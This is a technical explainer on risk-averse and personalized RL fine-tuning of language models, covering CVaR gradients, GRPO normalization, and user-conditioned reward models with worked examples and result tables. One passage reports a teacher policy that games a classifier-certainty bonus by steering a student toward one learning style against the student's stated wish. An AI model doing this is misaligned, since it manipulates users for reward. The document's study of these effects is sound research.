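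∇CVaR_α = (1/α) E[1{R ≤ q} (R − q) ∇log π(y | x)],

where 1{R ≤ q} is 1 for responses in the tail and 0 for all others. To estimate this from a batch of B responses, find the batch quantile, keep the responses below it, multiply each one's ∇log π by its distance R − q, add the results and divide by αB.

Every weight is negative or zero, so the update only lowers the probability of bad responses and shifts that probability to other responses. The q in R − q is necessary, even though it resembles a baseline. If q is 4 and the tail rewards are 1 and 3, leaving q out would make the worst responses more likely. Omitting an ordinary baseline doesn't change the expected gradient because its term averages to zero over all responses, but this no longer holds when the estimator discards responses based on their reward.

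For the same reason, the KL penalty needs more care. R contains log π, and differentiating it adds a term to the gradient. That term averages to zero in the standard objective, but here it is −(β/α) E[1{R ≤ q} ∇log π(y | x)], which generally isn't zero.

### Two samples out of twenty

Suppose a batch has 20 responses, the tail is 10%, and the three lowest rewards are −4, −1 and 1. If the threshold is the third-lowest reward, each tail response is weighted by its reward minus 1, divided by αB = 2. The two worst responses get weights of −2.5 and −1, and the other 18 get zero. Some definitions set the threshold at the second-lowest reward instead, so that response also gets zero weight and only the worst response determines the update.

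*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss of sample efficiency at a factor of 1/α, where α is the fraction of responses in the tail. With a 10% tail, a developer needs 200 responses to get 20 that contribute. A batch of 20 provides only 2, and if the individual terms are equally variable, averaging 2 instead of 20 makes the standard error about 3.2 times as large. Rare failures are also often missing from the batch, because a response that the policy produces once in 200 samples appears in only about 10% of batches of 20.

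The shortage gets worse as training succeeds, because a better policy samples fewer bad responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a second language model to produce low-reward responses that the policy might still give. Training then lowers the policy's probability of those responses, alongside an ordinary RLOO update. Sampling from two models roughly doubles the computation per step, so the experiments gave every method the same number of samples, and the policy trained this way received half as many updates.

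Even so, with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, their method achieved a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of very low rewards, at least where that frequency was already low. This result depends on training being close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, policies were still improving, and halving the updates left the method well behind.

### Starting risk-neutral and tightening gradually

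The CVaR gradient can also vanish. Suppose the reward is 0 for failure and 1 for success, the policy fails 20% of the time, and the tail is the worst 5% of responses. The 5% quantile is then 0. Failures get no weight because their reward equals that quantile, and successes get none because they lie outside the tail. The policy therefore stops learning even though it still fails.

Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. In one of their mazes, the short path usually gives the highest return, but a guard sometimes charges a heavy toll there, so a cautious agent should take the long path. When training used only the worst 5% of episodes, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch. None of those episodes was in the worst 5%, so training never reinforced the strategy.

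The usual remedy is to start at α = 1 and gradually lower it to the target. At α = 1, the estimator uses every response and becomes REINFORCE with the highest reward in the batch as its baseline. Greenberg and colleagues lowered α steadily over the first 80% of training and then held it constant.

This schedule restores the learning signal but weakens the risk aversion. When used alone, it led the maze agent to take the short path. The agent learned to take the long path only when training also oversampled episodes in which the guards imposed large penalties. A developer who adopts only the schedule for a language model may therefore get a policy that learned its behavior while training was still risk-neutral.

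### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) applied a gradual schedule to RLHF. The first iterations used whole batches, and later ones dropped the highest-return responses at a constant rate until only the worst fraction α remained. The policies started from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and were trained to continue prompts that were often negative or toxic. One task was to finish IMDB film reviews on a positive note, and two others were to write non-toxic continuations of text from the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts datasets.

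PPO then trained on the remaining responses. This isn't quite the CVaR gradient, because PPO compares each response with its critic's prediction instead of q. A response in the tail can score above that prediction, and PPO then makes it more likely. The method is therefore closer to ordinary PPO with extra training on difficult prompts.

It also takes the tail across all prompts in the batch. That makes sense for sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which score all texts on one scale. But a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores can shift by an arbitrary amount from prompt to prompt, so the "worst" responses might just belong to prompts with a low offset.

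The table gives average scores for GPT-2 on the test prompts with the most negative or toxic openings. Higher is better.

| Task | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The film review result varied considerably across three training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. On the same task, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

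Risk-averse training didn't lower average test reward. On film reviews and Jigsaw, the risk-averse policy scored higher across the range of prompts, not just on the hardest ones. During training, its average return including the KL penalty fell below that of standard RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to fewer high-return responses in each batch. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a fixed set of good texts is under the model, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on film reviews. Narrowing the tail from 40% to 20% raised test reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

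The risk-averse policy has higher reward everywhere but also higher perplexity, which suggests that it simply moved further from its starting point. Comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence from that point would show how much of the gain comes from focusing on the worst responses.

The drop in average reward is easier to see in work that limits harm separately from reward. Safe RLHF trains a second model to predict the harm, or cost, of a response, and keeps the policy's average cost below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole cost distribution instead. It compares each quantile of the policy's costs with the reference policy's, and requires the weighted sum of the improvements to reach a set level. Putting all the weight on the highest costs targets CVaR.

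In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the cost model classified 97% of responses as safe with the CVaR weighting and 93% with Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost but a higher average cost, and the reward model usually scored its responses as less helpful than Safe RLHF's. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds.

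The constraint also counts only the quantiles that improve, so a large gain at some quantiles can satisfy it while others get worse. But the guarantee that Chittepu and colleagues derive for CVaR requires that no quantile in the tail gets worse.

### One policy for several risk levels

A medical service and a creative writing tool may need different values of α, and training a separate policy for each takes a lot of compute. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy that takes α as an input. Each training step samples a value of α with each prompt, and the objective is the CVaR of the responses to that prompt at that α.

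A handful of responses to one prompt can't give a reliable 10% quantile, so a small network predicts the threshold from the prompt and α, the fraction of responses that should score below it. At α = 0.1, each response that scores above the threshold raises it by 1 unit, and each one that scores below lowers it by 9. These changes balance when 10% of responses score below the threshold.

The simplest way to supply α is to write it into the prompt. Liu and colleagues also tried using α to adjust the model's parameters, either in the final layer or in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The attention version stores five sets of parameter adjustments. A small gating network turns α into five weights, and the model adds the weighted sum of the adjustments to its attention parameters. For a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, this version needed about 1% more parameters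 and 8% more training time than a policy with one fixed risk level. Both parameter-based versions outperformed the prompt version.

Training used risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the main tests used the levels in between. The comparison policies came from Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives CVaR at two of the test levels, and higher values are better. CVaR rises with α for any policy, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

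| Policy | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately for the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One policy with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

The single policy nearly matched the separately trained ones. They were also close in comparisons judged by Gemma 4 31B, where the separate policies beat the single policy between 49% and 56% of the time.

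Whether anyone needs the adjustable level depends on the task. For film reviews, the policy trained at 0.1 did worse at α = 0.8 than the one trained at 0.9, so there was a trade-off, although seed-to-seed standard deviations of about 0.2 make the size of the gap uncertain. For harmlessness, the most cautious policy was close to the best at both levels, so a developer could use it everywhere. However, the harmlessness score doesn't measure helpfulness, so it can't detect the main drawback of caution, which is less helpful responses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mostly on reward and cost models and that human evaluation would be valuable.

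### Why dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise

Training a policy for its worst responses depends on knowing how bad they are, and standard GRPO discards much of that information when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of four responses score 2 and the fourth scores 1.99, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73. It would get the same advantage if it scored −10. In any group of K responses where all but one score the same, the advantage of the remaining response has magnitude √(K − 1), however large the gap in reward.

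Small reward gaps are often just noise in the reward model. Within one prompt, the division leaves the ratio of signal to noise unchanged. It does harm when prompts are combined, because a prompt whose responses are equally good now affects the policy as much as one whose responses really differ. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the mean squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate under this scaling. The bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance, so with the same noise, it is a hundred times higher for a prompt with a hundredth of the reward variance.

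*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy. It made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also reverse what a policy learns about rare losses. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the reward is the log of the probability the policy gave to the actual outcome. One sampled response predicts 90% and another predicts 99%. The overconfident response scores 0.10 higher if the event happens and 2.30 lower if it doesn't, so the calibrated response is better by about 0.14 on average. But in a group of two, the division gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the gap, so the overconfident response has an average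 advantage of +0.8. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds this bias toward overconfidence in GRPO and shows that without the division the gradient is approximately unbiased.

### Separating signal from noise within a group

Pan and colleagues keep the division and try to estimate how much of a group's variance is noise. Their estimate uses the calibrated quantile intervals from the previous section. The calibration is a form of conformal prediction, which relies on ranks. If a new rating comes from the same source as 999 held-out ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so a block size large enough to cover 900 of the held-out ratings also covers the new one with a probability of at least 90%.

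That guarantee holds on average over responses, whereas reweighting needs an interval that is reliable for each response. Pan and colleagues prove this stronger property only in the limit of infinite calibration data, assuming accurate quantiles and a rating distribution with a single peak. The single-peak assumption fails when a response splits raters into two camps.

The HelpSteer test described earlier gave similar results on two other datasets. The model explained 79.4% of the variance in ratings on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, against 77.0% and 95.5% for the best competing methods. Each method chose its own half of the responses, so these figures depend on which responses it selected as well as how well it predicted their ratings.

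The modified advantage applies the shrinking factor from the previous section and replaces the group's standard deviation with √S:

Aᵢ = S / (S + Nᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̄) / √S, with Nᵢ = (wᵢ / 1.645)² and S = max(0, V − N̄).

Here wᵢ is the width of the interval, V is the observed variance of the group's rewards, r̄ is their mean, and N̄ is the average of the Nᵢ. A small constant added to S prevents division by zero. If all responses are equally noisy, the formula equals the standard GRPO advantage times √(S/V). A prompt with three quarters of its variance due to noise then has half its usual influence, which corrects the problem described above.

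The noise estimate is doubtful. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, so dividing its full width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation, and squaring the result gives four times the variance. The interval also measures how ratings scatter around the median, but the reward rᵢ is the median. The model may predict the median accurately even when raters disagree widely, and subtracting their disagreement from V then removes real signal.

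Unequal noise can also make training push a good response down harder than standard GRPO does. In the earlier example of the bloated response, V was about 44. Suppose that response's noise variance is 160 and that of the other three is 1. S falls to about 3, and the bloated response's advantage drops from 1.66 to about 0.1, as intended. But the divisor √S is much smaller, so the advantage of the good response, which is still below the mean, falls from −0.15 to about −0.4.

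## Choosing which users to sample when the reward depends on the user

A user-conditioned reward model r(x, y, u) scores responses separately for users who want different things. The context u can be a profile, a cluster label or a learned vector. Conditioning on the user avoids the Borda ranking that pooled comparisons produce, but each training step requires a user as well as a prompt, so the developer has to choose a distribution of users to sample from.

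### One policy for everyone, or one that receives the context

Let ρ(u) be the distribution of users during training. For each prompt, a policy that doesn't receive u maximizes

E_{u∼ρ} E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r(x, y, u)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

Only the average reward Σ ρ(u) r(x, y, u) matters here, so ρ decides whose preferences win.

A policy that receives u maximizes

E_{u∼ρ}[E_{y∼π(·|x,u)}[r(x, y, u)] − β KL(π(· | x, u) ‖ π_ref(· | x))].

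A policy that could represent any function would reach the maximum for every user with ρ(u) above zero, however small. Real policies use the same parameters for all users and train for a limited time, so ρ mainly determines how much the policy trains on each user.

Suppose 80% of users are type 1 and 20% are type 2, and there are three possible responses. We leave out the KL penalty to keep the numbers simple.

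| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from type 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reward from type 2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average with 80% type 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Average with 50% type 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Lower of the two rewards | −1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A single policy trained on the actual population chooses A. With equal weights on the user types, it chooses C. If it must pick a single response to maximize the worst-case reward, it chooses B. A is best when type 1 makes up more than about 76.5% of users, B is best between 55.6% and 76.5%, and C is best below 55.6%. If type 1's share is estimated at 80% but is actually 76%, the policy chooses A even though B is better.

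A conditioned policy gives A to type 1 and C to type 2, for an average reward of 0.96. Compared with always giving A, type 1's reward is unchanged and type 2's rises from −1 to 0.8. But the policy needs a reliable context for each user at deployment. A developer can prepare for missing contexts by sometimes leaving the context blank in training, but the policy's behavior on blank contexts then follows the first objective, and ρ again determines which type's preferences the policy favors.

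### Which population to train for

The easiest users to sample are the annotators in the preference data. The reward model was trained on their comparisons, so its rewards are more reliable for them than for anyone else. But annotators may differ from the people who will use the system, and some label far more than others. If one annotator supplied 1,000 comparisons and ten others supplied 100 each, drawing a random comparison and using its annotator's context selects the first annotator half the time. Drawing annotators at random instead fixes that imbalance, but they may still differ from the system's users.

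A developer who wants the highest average reward over actual requests would naturally sample users according to expected deployment traffic. This gives more weight to people who use the system often, and the imbalance can reinforce itself. If type 2 users keep getting response A and leave, the next round of logs contains fewer of them, and the average favors A even more.

Giving every cluster of users equal weight prevents a large cluster from having more influence than a small one, but it makes the outcome depend on how the clustering algorithm divides users. Splitting type 1 into two clusters with identical tastes raises its total weight from one half to two thirds, which changes the best single response from C to B. Small clusters also have few comparisons, so their reward estimates are less accurate, and equal weighting gives these estimates as much influence as the more accurate ones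 from large clusters. Sampling a small cluster more often doesn't reduce the error, because it adds no information about what the cluster's members want.

Equal weights are easier to defend for a conditioned policy, since extra training on type 2 users doesn't stop the policy from giving A to type 1 users. Equal weights may even be necessary. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, argue that when some user groups are much larger than others, training tends to settle on a policy that suits the majority and stops exploring what minorities prefer. Weighting users doesn't correct for reward models that score some users on a larger scale than others. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses that problem by normalizing rewards separately for each preference cluster.

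### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of fixing a population, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for the group that the current policy serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues first derive an impossibility result for aligning a policy to diverse preferences with a single reward model. They then fit a mixture of reward models by expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating which model explains which data and refitting the models. For a single policy without context, the training objective is

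max over π of min over u of E_{y∼π}[r(x, y, u)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the same as letting an adversary choose ρ to make the average reward as low as possible.

In the example, B has the highest worst-case reward of any single response, but mixing responses does better. A policy that gives B two thirds of the time and C one third of the time earns an average reward of 0.467 from both types, whereas always giving B earns only 0.3 from type 2. The adversary's best population is 5/9 type 1 and 4/9 type 2, for which B and C have the same average reward. Without a KL penalty, training on that fixed population can't find the mix, because B alone, C alone and any mixture of them score equally well. The usual approach is to update the population weights along with the policy, raising the weight of whichever type currently has the lowest reward. This can make the policy swing between B and C,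 but a KL penalty dampens the swings because it favors spreading probability over several responses.

The guarantee lowers the majority's reward. Over the actual population, the mix has a mean reward of 0.467, compared with 0.6 for always giving A.

In a small-scale test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a policy for a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that wanted concise text, and its responses were both positive and concise. The two wishes are compatible, so this test is easier than the example above, where type 1's favorite response is type 2's least favorite. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran larger experiments with Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

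The max-min objective depends on the zero point of each group's rewards, which comparisons can't measure. Adding 2 to all of type 2's rewards leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but A now has a reward of 1 from both types and becomes the best worst-case response. The developer therefore needs a common zero point before judging which group is worst off. One option is to measure each group's gain over the average reward it gets from the reference policy. The developer must still choose a scale for each group's rewards.

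Noise causes a second problem, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. If ten groups are equally well served and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be about 0.15 too low on average. Training then concentrates on a group that only appears to be doing badly, often one with few comparisons. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites later work on group-robust preference optimization without a separate reward model. There is a similar risk in such a method if a developer treats the group with the highest preference loss as the worst off, since inconsistent labels also produce a high loss.

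### Learning the user context from a few answers

Training on clusters requires deciding how many kinds of users there are. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead learn a continuous context, a hidden vector z for each user. The reward is r(x, y, z), and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to each user separately.

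Nobody observes z, and averaging over every value it could take is too expensive. Variational preference learning (VPL) therefore trains an encoder, a network that takes several comparisons D_h from one annotator h and outputs a normal distribution q(z | D_h). A prior p(z), such as a standard normal distribution, describes users about whom nothing is known. If c is the annotator's choice in some comparison, then

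log ∫ P(c | z) p(z) dz = log E_q[P(c | z) p(z) / q(z | D_h)] ≥ E_q[log P(c | z)] − KL(q(z | D_h) ‖ p(z)).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Training maximizes the right side, usually with a weight η on the KL term. The KL term keeps the encoder's distributions close to the prior. It is separate from the KL penalty on the policy.

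To train a policy, VPL draws z from the prior, gives it to both the policy and the reward model, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. At deployment, a new user labels a few pairs of responses, the encoder turns the labels into a distribution over z, and the policy receives a sample from that distribution. The policy needs no further training for that user.

Poddar and colleagues trained policies only in simulated control tasks, such as moving an agent through a maze to a user's preferred goal. With language models, they tested only the reward model. One dataset, built from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, had two simulated users, one preferring the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. Given eight labeled pairs as context, a VPL reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, against 49.8% for a standard Bradley-Terry model. The two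 users disagreed on every pair in the dataset, so a model without context could hardly do better than chance. With four simulated users, the gap was smaller (61.5% against 53.5%).

The answers used to infer z must also be reliable. VPL still did better than the standard model when Poddar and colleagues flipped 25% of them, but at 50% the answers contained no information and VPL's accuracy fell to that of the standard model.

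The prior is a doubtful source of users for training a language model. With two types of users, the encoder's vectors can form two clusters, but a single normal distribution also puts probability between and around them. The reward model was never trained on vectors from those regions, so its rewards there may not match what any real user wants. Poddar and colleagues set η to 0 in their UltraFeedback experiments, so nothing pulled the encoder's distributions toward the prior. This doesn't affect their accuracy results, but training a policy with that reward model on samples from the prior might optimize it for preferences that no real user has.

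A safer method is to draw a real annotator and then sample z from that annotator's q(z | D_h). *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) defines its policy objective this way but doesn't report training a policy with it. Sampling from real annotators makes the vectors more realistic, but it again raises the question of how well annotators represent users.

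### When the learned context stops mattering

Raising η brings the encoder's distributions closer to the prior but increases the risk of posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the same distribution for every annotator and the reward no longer depends on z. A policy trained on such a reward model receives a context, but using it doesn't increase the reward, so the policy learns the same behavior for everyone.

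Kim and Kim give two likely reasons why the reward model learns not to use the vector z. First, noisy comparisons of long texts are hard to compress into one vector, so z is unreliable early in training. Second, the reward model receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict many choices without knowing the user. Once the reward doesn't depend on z, making the encoder more informative has no benefit, and the KL term pushes the encoder's output to the prior.

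Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), starts by creating an imaginary opposite of each annotator, who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. On a simple dataset about pets, when VPL worked, the encoder gave opposites means of roughly equal size and opposite sign, with about the same variance. When it collapsed, both were the same. SPL adds a loss that rewards the mirrored pattern:

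½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + ½w(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

Here μ and ℓ are the encoder's mean and log-variance for the annotator, μ_swap and ℓ_swap are the same for the opposite annotator, and w is a small weight. The first term is about 1 when the two means are identical and nonzero, and about 0 when they are exactly mirrored.

SPL also passes z through a series of invertible transformations, called a flow, that can turn the normal distribution into a more complex one. The differences between the annotator and the opposite control how far each transformation shifts z, and their similarities control how much it stretches z. The reward model then uses z to rescale and shift its representation of the response, so z can have a stronger effect for some users than for others.

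The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and both methods use the same η. A coordinate of z counts as active if its mean varies noticeably between annotators, so a value of 0% active coordinates indicates collapse.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 2 user types | Active coordinates | Accuracy, 4 user types | Active coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 62.6% | n/a | 57.4% | n/a |
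| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four user types, VPL collapsed at all three values of η that Kim and Kim tried, and SPL gained about five points. With two user types, VPL had active coordinates but was no more accurate than the standard model. Active coordinates therefore show that the encoder distinguishes annotators, but not that this improves the reward. (The accuracies can't be compared with those from Poddar and colleagues, whose standard model scored close to 50% on their version of the two-user data.)

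The flow seems to be the essential part. Without it, the mirrored loss and the new way of using z together gave 56.9% accuracy and no active coordinates. Combining the flow with either one gave about 62.1%. SPL also needs enough comparisons from each user. With a 3-billion-parameter model and only two to four comparisons per user, its accuracy was 58.1%, against 56.9% for the standard model.

Mirroring makes the prior an even worse source of users for policy training. A standard normal distribution gives z and −z the same probability, so if mirroring works as intended, a sample is as likely to resemble the imaginary opposite of an annotator as a real one. In the four-user data, the opposites prefer responses that are less helpful, less honest, less truthful or worse at following instructions.

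### Describing users with a few weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that all users care about the same few qualities but weigh them differently. User i's reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y) = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ φⱼ(x, y),

where the φⱼ are base reward functions and the λᵢⱼ are the user's weights. The method learns both from comparisons by many users. A new user then only needs a new weight vector, which is an ordinary logistic regression because the base functions stay fixed.

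The user next compares the pair of responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain given the answers so far. If earlier answers make clear how much the user likes brevity but not how much they like formality, a useful pair differs mainly in formality. The 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

When the reward is linear, a policy that doesn't receive the user context has average reward E_ρ[λ] · φ(x, y), so the user distribution matters only through the average weights. If half the users want long answers and the other half want short ones with equal strength, length drops out of the average reward, just as it would if nobody cared about length. A policy that receives the user context can give each group the length it prefers.

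The training population must still vary enough to separate the base functions. If every annotator weighs brevity twice as heavily as formality, the comparisons reveal only that combination, and the model can't describe a new user who cares about brevity alone. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) similarly argues that a learner needs to observe users whose preferences reveal the shared directions that matter for individual recommendations.

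Shenfeld and colleagues say that ten answers are enough to infer a user's reward. They tested their method with 28 volunteers, using 15 answers from each person to learn the weights on the base functions and 15 more comparisons for evaluation. The base functions came entirely from simulated preferences. The volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This is stronger evidence than simulated users can provide. But the default response used no information about the user, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain requires reward factorization.

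In a comparison on simulated users, personalized responses from factorization beat the initial model's response 77% of the time after 5 answers, and those from VPL did so 78% of the time. After 20 answers, the rates were 85% for factorization and 80% for VPL.

These experiments adapted responses at inference time, for example by generating several and choosing the one with the highest personal reward. They didn't train a policy for each user or a conditioned policy, so they didn't have to choose which users to sample for policy training, but each request took more computation.

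### Training under a belief about an unknown user

Often a conversation starts with no information about the user. Wan and colleagues model this as a partially observable problem in which the user type u stays hidden and the policy acts on a belief b(u), a probability for each type. After each user reply, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

b_new(u) ∝ P(reply | conversation, u) · b_old(u).

The reward for a response is r(x, y, u) averaged over user types under the current belief, Σ b(u) r(x, y, u). At the start, the belief is the population distribution, so the problem resembles training one policy for everyone. As the user's replies reveal their type, the belief becomes more concentrated and the problem becomes closer to training a policy conditioned on the user type.

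In the example, the initial belief is 80% type 1, so A is the best immediate response, with an average reward of 0.6. Suppose the policy asks a question and gets a reply that is three times as likely from type 2 as from type 1. The odds of type 1 fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of 57%, and B becomes the best response. A question whose reply always identified the type would raise the average reward to 0.96, so it would be worth asking if the user's time and annoyance reduced the reward by less than 0.36.

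Reinforcement learning may not discover that asking the user questions helps, because the benefit only shows up later in the conversation. Wan and colleagues add a bonus after each turn equal to the increase in the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the true user type. They cite a theorem that bonuses of this form don't change the optimal policy, but it applies to discounted rewards without a fixed end. In a finite conversation without discounting, the bonuses add up to the classifier's final probability minus its initial one. Unless the last turn cancels the final probability, this total rewards identifying the user and can change the optimal policy.

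A teacher model was trained to talk with simulated students who had one of two learning styles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the results. The policy with the bonus won 75.25% of comparisons with the baseline on personalization but only 40.25% on conversation quality. A version that used the increase in log probability did better overall, winning 74% on personalization and 57.5% on quality.

A bonus for the classifier's accuracy at every turn, rather than for the increase in accuracy, led to needlessly long conversations. A bonus for the classifier's certainty, whether or not it was right, gave the policy a reason to steer students toward one type. In one conversation, the teacher insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories.

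The main reward in the teaching experiment didn't depend on the student's learning style. The results therefore show that a bonus can teach a policy to find out about its user, but they don't test the full objective, which averages a user-conditioned reward over the belief about the user. The accuracy bonus also requires the true user type during training, which is easy to get for simulated users but would need labels for real ones.

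### Testing whether the policy uses the context

A conditioned policy can produce nearly the same responses for everyone, and its average reward may not reveal this when one user type is common. A direct test is to swap contexts between users. For each prompt, take a user u and another user u′ with different preferences, sample a response y with context u and a response y′ with context u′, and score both with u's reward:

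G = E[r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u)].

If the policy's responses don't depend on the context, G is zero on average. In the example, the conditioned policy earns 0.96 with the correct contexts. After a swap, type 1 gets C and type 2 gets A, and the average falls to −0.04, so G is 1.00. Type 1 loses 0.8 and type 2 loses 1.8. Drawing u′ at random from the population would reduce G to about 0.42 because most users would get a context of their own type.

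A value of G near zero could also mean that the reward model has collapsed, so the reward model needs its own test first. Kim and Kim compared how well the reward model predicted a user's choices from the inferred z and from random noise. The difference persisted during SPL training but stayed negligible for VPL. If the reward model passes this test and G is still near zero, the problem is in the policy.

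A large G doesn't prove that personalization helps, because a wrong context may do a lot of damage. The policy with correct contexts should also beat the best policy without context, which earns 0.6 in the example. The developer should repeat the comparison using the users' own judgments, on prompts that weren't used to infer their contexts, to avoid rewarding the policy for errors in its reward model.

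## Computing advantages when users reward on different scales

After choosing which users to sample, the developer has to turn their rewards into advantages, but some users score everything higher than others. Suppose an easily pleased user gives two responses 0.9 and 0.8, and a demanding user gives two other responses 0.3 and 0.1. The advantages depend on which mean the developer subtracts from each reward and which standard deviation, if any, the developer divides by.

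| | Easily pleased user, better response | Easily pleased user, worse response | Demanding user, better response | Demanding user, worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Minus the pooled mean (0.525) | +0.375 | +0.275 | −0.225 | −0.425 |
| The same, divided by the pooled standard deviation | +1.12 | +0.82 | −0.67 | −1.27 |
| Minus the user's own mean | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
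| The same, divided by the user's own standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

With the pooled mean as the baseline, training makes both of the demanding user's responses less likely, including the better one. With each user's own mean, training makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely for both users.

### A pooled mean mostly adds noise

Using the pooled mean instead of the demanding user's own mean lowers all of that user's advantages by 0.325. If the policy receives the user context, this shift doesn't change the expected gradient, because it doesn't depend on the response.

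However, the shift adds noise, which slows the policy's learning. *Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing a pooled mean with subgroup means lowers the variance of the advantages by exactly the variance between the subgroup means. In the example, the variance falls from 0.112 to 0.006.

Zhu and colleagues designed their method for models that can use a search engine, and they group responses into subgroups by number of searches. The method is safer when the subgroups are users. Comparing responses only within a subgroup removes the policy's incentive to choose a better number of searches. Grouping by user doesn't remove a useful incentive in this way, because the policy doesn't choose its user.

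The shift doesn't always cancel. Standard GRPO averages the loss over a response's tokens, which divides that response's gradient by its length |y|. A constant shift c then contributes

c E[∇log π(y) / |y|] = c ∇E[1/|y|],

which generally isn't zero. A positive shift favors short responses and a negative one favors long responses. With a pooled mean, the demanding user would therefore tend to get longer answers merely for giving low scores.

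### Personalized GRPO

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, by Jialu Wang and colleagues at Apple, replaces the group's mean and standard deviation with running statistics for each cluster of users. The advantage of response i for a user in cluster c is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ_c) / (σ_c + ε),

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards seen for that cluster during training, and ε is a small constant. The algorithm stores only a count, a mean and a sum of squared deviations per cluster. During a warm-up phase, while a cluster has few rewards, it uses batch statistics instead.

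The method assumes that users fall into meaningful clusters with different reward distributions, that every training example has a cluster label, and that users' preferences stay the same.

In the main test, a model had to pick which of four films a user in the MovieLens-1M dataset watched next. It received a reward for the right answer and a much smaller one for correct formatting. Wang and colleagues sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

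| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO, with statistics per cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO, one cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Personalized GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| Personalized GRPO, ten clusters with random labels | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

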